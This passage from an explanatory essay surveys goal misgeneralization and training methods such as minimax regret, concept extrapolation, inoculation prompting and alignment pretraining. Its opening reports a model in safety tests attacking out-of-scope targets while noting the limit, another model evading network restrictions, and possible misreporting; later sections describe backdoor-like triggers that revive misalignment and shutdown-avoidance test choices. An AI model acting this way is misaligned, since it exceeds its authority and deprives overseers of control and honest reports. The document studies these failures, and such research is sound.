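The public reports don't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra knew it was exceeding its authority. The evidence is better for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which the UK's AI Security Institute tested in simulated cybersecurity tasks before release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on other software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was tested fewer times. In some runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that an action was outside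 the permitted scope, then took it anyway. Its reasons included that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

Someone who thinks that anything not forbidden is allowed has a different concept of permission from someone who thinks they need to ask. But that difference can't explain the model's behaviour in every test. Some instructions stated that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the model still attacked unlisted targets. In those runs it had the information it needed, and where its reasoning also recognised the limit, it wasn't missing the concept. Either the concept had too little influence on its actions, or the goal of finishing the task outweighed it.

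The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. A model that believes nothing is real could treat an attack as harmless and still respect limits elsewhere. Real incidents make that possibility less reassuring. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes one on 20 September, in which another OpenAI model got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot.

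Misreporting is harder to explain as a misunderstanding of scope, because an agent that exceeds its authority after misreading its instructions has no reason to hide what it did. But a model can also misreport its work because it has lost track of a long task, or because training rewarded reports that sounded complete. Researchers could distinguish confusion from concealment by comparing what a model falsely reports with what it omits. A confused model should sometimes report actions it never took, whereas one that is concealing something should mostly omit actions its users would have objected to.

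## Methods for keeping a system on the intended concept

The agent that policed a public goods game went wrong because only one in 100 non-contributors in its training was unable to pay. Its developers could have added more such players if they had known this exception mattered, but developers often won't know which exceptions matter. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) tested a training method that searches for such exceptions automatically.

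### Searching for the cases an agent gets wrong

The search relies on regret, which is the difference between the reward an agent gets in a situation and the most that any agent could have got there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the situation, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the policy's expected reward in that situation under the intended goal.

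Suppose each situation contains one non-contributor, and the agent always penalises that player. If the player is a free rider, the agent earns 1 point, which is the maximum, so its regret is 0. If the player was unable to pay, the agent loses 2 points when it could have lost none, so its regret is 2. If only one non-contributor in 100 was unable to pay, the agent's average regret is 0.02, and ordinary training puts little pressure on the agent to change.

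Minimax regret training adds a second procedure, the adversary, which chooses the situations that the agent trains on. It looks for the mix of situations $\Lambda$ in which the agent's regret is greatest, while the agent learns to make that greatest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\,G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

If the agent penalises everyone, the adversary will keep presenting players who can't pay. This raises the average regret from 0.02 to 2, which gives the agent a strong incentive to spare them. Once it does, those players no longer produce regret and the adversary moves on to something else. None of this requires telling the adversary what the proxy goal is.

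An adversary that selects training environments for low reward, rather than high regret, could keep choosing ones that no agent can solve. In a maze where a wall surrounds the cheese, for example, every agent scores zero, so the agent learns nothing from training there. Regret in that maze is also zero because no agent could do better, so an adversary that selects for high regret will not choose it.

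Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the choice of objective matters when training is imperfect. If ordinary training stops once the agent is within 0.03 points of the best possible average, it could produce an agent that penalises everyone, because that agent falls short by only 0.02. In the poorer community, the same agent would fall short by 0.8 points per non-contributor. If minimax training gets within 0.03 of its own optimum, the agent can't fall short by more than 0.03 under any mix of situations available to the adversary. The proof doesn't show that training will get that close.

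The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see the relevant difference. Suppose the notes about illness are blank and the agent penalises a fraction $q$ of non-contributors. Its regret is $1-q$ for a free rider and $2q$ for someone who couldn't contribute. Minimax training minimises the larger of the two, which happens when $q$ is one third. It would therefore favour an agent that lets two thirds of non-contributors off at random, even if 99 in 100 are free riders. The method protects against rare cases by ignoring how rare they are, and this works badly when motives are hidden.

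### How rare the exceptions can be

The researchers trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of distinguishing cases from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They also trained agents with no distinguishing cases and with only distinguishing cases. The last column of the table shows roughly how many distinguishing cases the agents needed to learn the intended goal under ordinary training.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
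|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the top left corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Usually few keys and many chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Regret-based training usually needed fewer distinguishing cases. In the first maze, every version of it worked when 1 percent of cases were distinguishing, and some worked with less. The most capable adversary could edit mazes as well as replay them. When the researchers also gave it the exact best score for each maze, training with it produced agents that generalised well in all three kinds of maze, even when only 1 maze in 100,000 was a distinguishing case.

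Developers rarely know the best possible score, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the highest score the agent had achieved in that maze. This failed with the keys and chests. When chests are scarce, an agent seldom gets a high score by chance, so the estimate is too low and understates how much the agent's mistakes reduce its score. With this estimate, training with the adversary that could edit mazes did worse than ordinary training. When training contained no distinguishing cases, the adversary could help only if its edits could create them.

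The method also assumes that the reward is correct in rare cases. Suppose a supervisor wrongly gives a point for penalising a player whose tokens were lost on the way. An agent that spares this player incurs regret, so the adversary will look for more players like him and train the agent to penalise them. Searching for difficult cases can therefore make a supervisor's mistakes more harmful, and supervisors are most likely to make mistakes in those cases.

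### Keeping more than one goal in mind

Sometimes an agent can observe a new setting before anyone can reward it there. Concept extrapolation uses those observations to find different goals that fit the training equally well. The agent can then ask a person which one is right, or act in a way that is acceptable under all of them.

A related method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs. It requires every output to fit the labelled training data, but penalises the outputs for giving related answers on new, unlabelled data. If one output tracks how much a player delivered, another might come to track whether the player chose to withhold.

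*CoinRun* describes a test of ACE, a concept extrapolation algorithm from the company Aligned AI, in the game where agents had learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin in new places and recorded what it saw, without receiving any reward. ACE compared these images with the training images and produced two possible goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end.

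In one version, a person looked at two pictures, one for each goal, and picked the right one. The agent then practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen goal as its reward. In the other version, a cautious agent pursued the average of the two goals and didn't need a person to choose between them. The table gives the share of 50,000 new levels in which each agent got the coin.

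| Agent | Got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50 |
| Ordinary training | 59.13 |
| ACE, cautious | 65.42 |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70 |

The agent that had a person's answer also turned back for coins it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall at the end. This behaviour is better evidence than the scores that the first agent's goal had changed. But that agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and unlike the ordinary agent, it had practised on levels of the new kind.

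Aligned AI ran this test itself, in a single game. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it finds the goals, and no independent evaluation seems to have been published. The result shows that one answer from a person can be enough when the right goal is among the options, but it doesn't show how often one answer will be enough.

When an agent averages over the goals it might have, its caution depends on how many points each goal assigns. Suppose the policing agent can't tell whether it should penalise everyone who contributes nothing or only free riders. Penalising a sick player is worth 1 point under the first goal and −2 under the second. The average is −0.5, so the agent spares him. If the penalty were worth −0.5 under the second goal, the average would be 0.25 and the agent would penalise him. Averaging therefore protects the sick player only if someone has assigned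 a large enough negative score to penalising him.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Developers can sometimes identify an unwanted behaviour that a language model would learn from its training data before they train it. In October 2025, two teams independently described a method for such cases, called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to every training example, leave the answers unchanged, and remove the instruction after training.

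*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the technique with maths questions, all answered in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on them learned both habits. When the training examples also said "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English, often in capitals. The instruction had already made Spanish likely, so training did little to strengthen that habit.

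This follows from the loss function in the earlier prediction game. Suppose the model gives Spanish a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The instruction then cuts the loss for a Spanish answer from 6.6 bits to 0.07, so gradient descent pushes the model much less toward speaking Spanish everywhere. This resembles the blocking that could keep the policing agent from learning about ability to pay, but here it helps the developers.

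The same method, here adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data, greatly reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow narrow training on bad examples. It worked in models trained on insecure code, on cheating in tests, and on odd tastes such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned these narrow habits. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any fault in the code didn't reduce the misalignment, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

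Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether the method keeps a model from relying on a proxy. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the ambiance always got 3 or 4 and the rest got 0 to 2, so the model could do well by checking for ambiance. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews about ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Naming the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well.

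The developers therefore have to know what the proxy is and find an instruction that works. Small changes in wording can matter. On a maths task designed to teach flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues suggest trying each instruction on the model before training and choosing the one that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. In four tests, the correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it later worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, no instruction produced the behaviour beforehand, so the measure was no help. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often fail to bring out harmful behaviour before training, perhaps because the model refuses.

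Developers could use the method when their labels for free riders are poor. If the labellers had marked everyone who delivered nothing as a free rider, each training example could include an instruction to ignore why people delivered nothing. The model might then learn the format of the task without learning to blame people who were ill. But this would only help if the model already had a better concept of free riding, as a language model probably would and a maze agent would not.

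### Misconduct that returns with a cue

Inoculated models can look safe in ordinary tests and still misbehave when a question resembles their training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that the inoculating instruction could bring the misconduct back, as could harmless instructions of a similar form and even instructions with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning, but it did not disappear. This matters outside the laboratory because Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models.

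Diluting bad examples with good ones can also leave misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90 percent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, but the figure rose to 25 percent when the prompt asked for answers as a Python string.

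A model trained to judge free riders could have faults that are hidden in the same way. It might excuse sick players when the question is in plain English but condemn them when the same facts appear in the table format of its training data. Developers who tested it only in plain English would think it had learned the right concept.

Researchers have started looking for ways to predict or remove these triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one the inoculating instruction produces. Similarity between the internal states predicted the triggers better than similarity between the two texts did, so developers might find some triggers by examining the model's internal activity.

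*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English description of the bad behaviour with a new word that users can't simply type. When a user typed the description, 12 to 32 percent of answers in the main comparisons were misaligned after ordinary inoculation, compared with at most 8 percent after inoculation with the new word. But one of the three model families lost some of the behaviour it was supposed to learn, and the method failed on two other tasks.

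*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) instead used a new word at an earlier stage of training. Every cue the researchers tested raised the rate of misconduct. Prompts that negated the inoculating instruction often raised it too, which suggests that the model had learned to react more to the word than to the sentence's meaning.

### What the training text says about AI

Developers can also act before a model learns any particular task. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that differed in what it said about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems in difficult situations, which made up about 1 percent of the total.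 The AI systems behaved well in the third model's documents and badly in the fourth's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding being shut down. The invented documents had described situations similar to some of the scenarios but not the others. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

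| Training text | Similar situations in the documents (%) | No similar situations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI helped more than removing discussion of AI, and the effect extended to situations that the documents had not covered. The effect also persisted after all four models went through the same fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by no more than 4 percentage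 points.

These effects are large, but the models only had to choose between two written options. A model may have learned which option an AI assistant is supposed to pick without learning to act that way over a long task.

After fine-tuning, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI unexpectedly chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. This complicates the idea that models come to behave like the AI described in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing many examples of bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

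### Giving the reasons for good conduct

The documents about well-behaved AI also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. In principle, such explanations could help rule out mistaken lessons that examples alone leave open. If an agent spares Ben, who contributed nothing, a learner might conclude that it should spare first offenders, players who apologise, or Ben in particular. If the text explains that Ben had lost his tokens on the way, most of these rules become less plausible.

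We can't tell from the experiment how much the explanations helped, because none of the four models was trained on the same stories without them. A direct test would train one model on the acts alone and another on the acts with reasons, then compare them on cases where the most obvious rule and the stated reason lead to different decisions. It should also include some bad reasons. If a model trained on "we spared him because he is popular" spared popular free riders, it would have learned from the content of the explanations and not just from the extra text.

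### How long good conduct lasts

Developers may get a model to act on the right concept and then train it further on something else. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study when the later training undoes the earlier training. In their setup, many copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each round, people reward one of the two actions. The copies that chose it multiply, and the others disappear.

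If people reward the task in 80 percent of rounds and conduct in the rest, an individual copy does best by always choosing the task. But if every copy does this, the first round that rewards conduct eliminates them all. The population grows fastest when 80 percent of copies choose the task and 20 percent choose conduct, even though each copy then succeeds only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time.

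An agent can approach these proportions by counting. For each kind of situation, it records how often the situation has come up ($n$) and how often people rewarded the task ($k$), and it chooses the task with probability

$$f = \frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent the system's inclination before it has any experience. If both are 1, this inclination starts at one half. Brennan and colleagues use the term "socialization" for learning from human rewards in this way.

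Suppose the policing agent has met 100 players who couldn't pay, and people rewarded it every time for sparing them. Its probability of penalising the next one is 1/102, or about 1 percent. The developers then train it with an automatic scorer that rewards penalties even when the player can't pay. After $n$ more such players, the probability is $(1+n)/(102+n)$. The table compares this agent with one that gradually forgets earlier rewards. After each player, the second agent's probability moves a tenth of the way towards the action that was just rewarded.

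| Unable players met in later training | Penalises, counting everything (%) | Penalises, forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 7.3 | 52.2 |
| 12 | 11.4 | 71.8 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 100.0 |

After 100 original lessons, the counting agent needs as many contrary lessons to return to even odds, but it will probably penalise someone unfairly within the first 12. After 1,000 original lessons, it needs 1,000 contrary ones to return to even odds and will probably penalise someone unfairly within the first 37. Ten times as many original lessons therefore delay the first violation only about threefold. Running many copies shortens the delay. If 100 copies, each with 100 original lessons, judge the first such player independently, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one penalises him.

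Developers could forbid the act outright. Later training would not undo the prohibition, but experience could not correct it. In the model, if people reward the forbidden act in 5 percent of cases, a population that never performs it survives an average of only 20 cases. Similarly, a ban on penalising anyone who reports an illness would protect the sick, but it would also protect free riders who learned to lie about being ill.

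### Small networks that remember or forget

Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks on 144 situations that differed in how much was at stake for the task and for conduct. In 60 of these situations, people never rewarded the task. The networks trained for 20,000 rounds with human-style rewards, then for 3,000 rounds in which only the task earned a reward.

Some of the networks learned to predict which action people would reward. One of these kept training on all its examples so far, and after about 21 contrary examples in each of 60 situations, it broke the rules in those situations 12 percent of the time. Another, which trained only on the newest example, broke them more than 97 percent of the time after three or four contrary examples.

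Keeping the whole history also preserves bad behavior the network has learned. When the researchers reversed the order and trained the networks on task rewards first, the network that kept its whole history still broke the rules about 10 percent of the time after 20,000 rounds of human-style rewards, while the one that forgot had fallen below that rate within about 30 rounds.

The researchers then raised the value of the task to twice the highest level in training, in situations where people had never rewarded it. The networks that predicted rewards chose the task 8 or 9 percent of the time. The networks that learned to repeat their own rewarded actions had followed the rule perfectly within the training range, but now chose the task 69 or 83 percent of the time, depending on whether they kept their history.

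Another network received an extra input that marked the situations in which people never reward the task. It still chose the task 43 percent of the time at the highest value, about five times as often as a similar network without that input. Giving a system a feature that corresponds to the concept doesn't ensure that it will rely on that feature.

Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether language models learn in the same way, but they don't claim that the models do. Their own agents can't ask for clarification or manipulate whoever rewards them, and the researchers assume that an agent can recognise which situation it is in. For free riding, much of the difficulty is in recognising that a torn bag and a broken leg are both excuses. An agent that counted them separately could learn to spare everyone with a torn bag and still be undecided about the first player with a broken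 leg. Socialization teaches agents whatever people reward, so a community that rewarded the punishment of sick players would teach its agents to punish them.

### Who supplies the cases

Suppose a player gives his 20 tokens to a sick neighbour, who pays them into the project under her own name. He could have paid them in himself but chose not to. Few people would call him a free rider, but an agent that had learned to excuse only players who could not pay would penalise him.

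An adversary could find this case only if the simulated game let players give one another tokens, and the agent would learn from it only if the reward was right. Concept extrapolation would require the system to observe such a gift and a person to explain what it meant. Someone would have to describe the mistake before they could inoculate a model against it or write a document in which an AI handles the case well. A counting agent would need to meet the generous player and be rewarded for sparing him.

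Developers can widen the search by using language models to generate unusual cases. This takes little effort, but a model that relies on the same proxy may fail to produce the cases that would expose it. Players in a real game might supply better cases because they have reasons to argue about who did their share, though someone still has to decide which of their excuses are valid.
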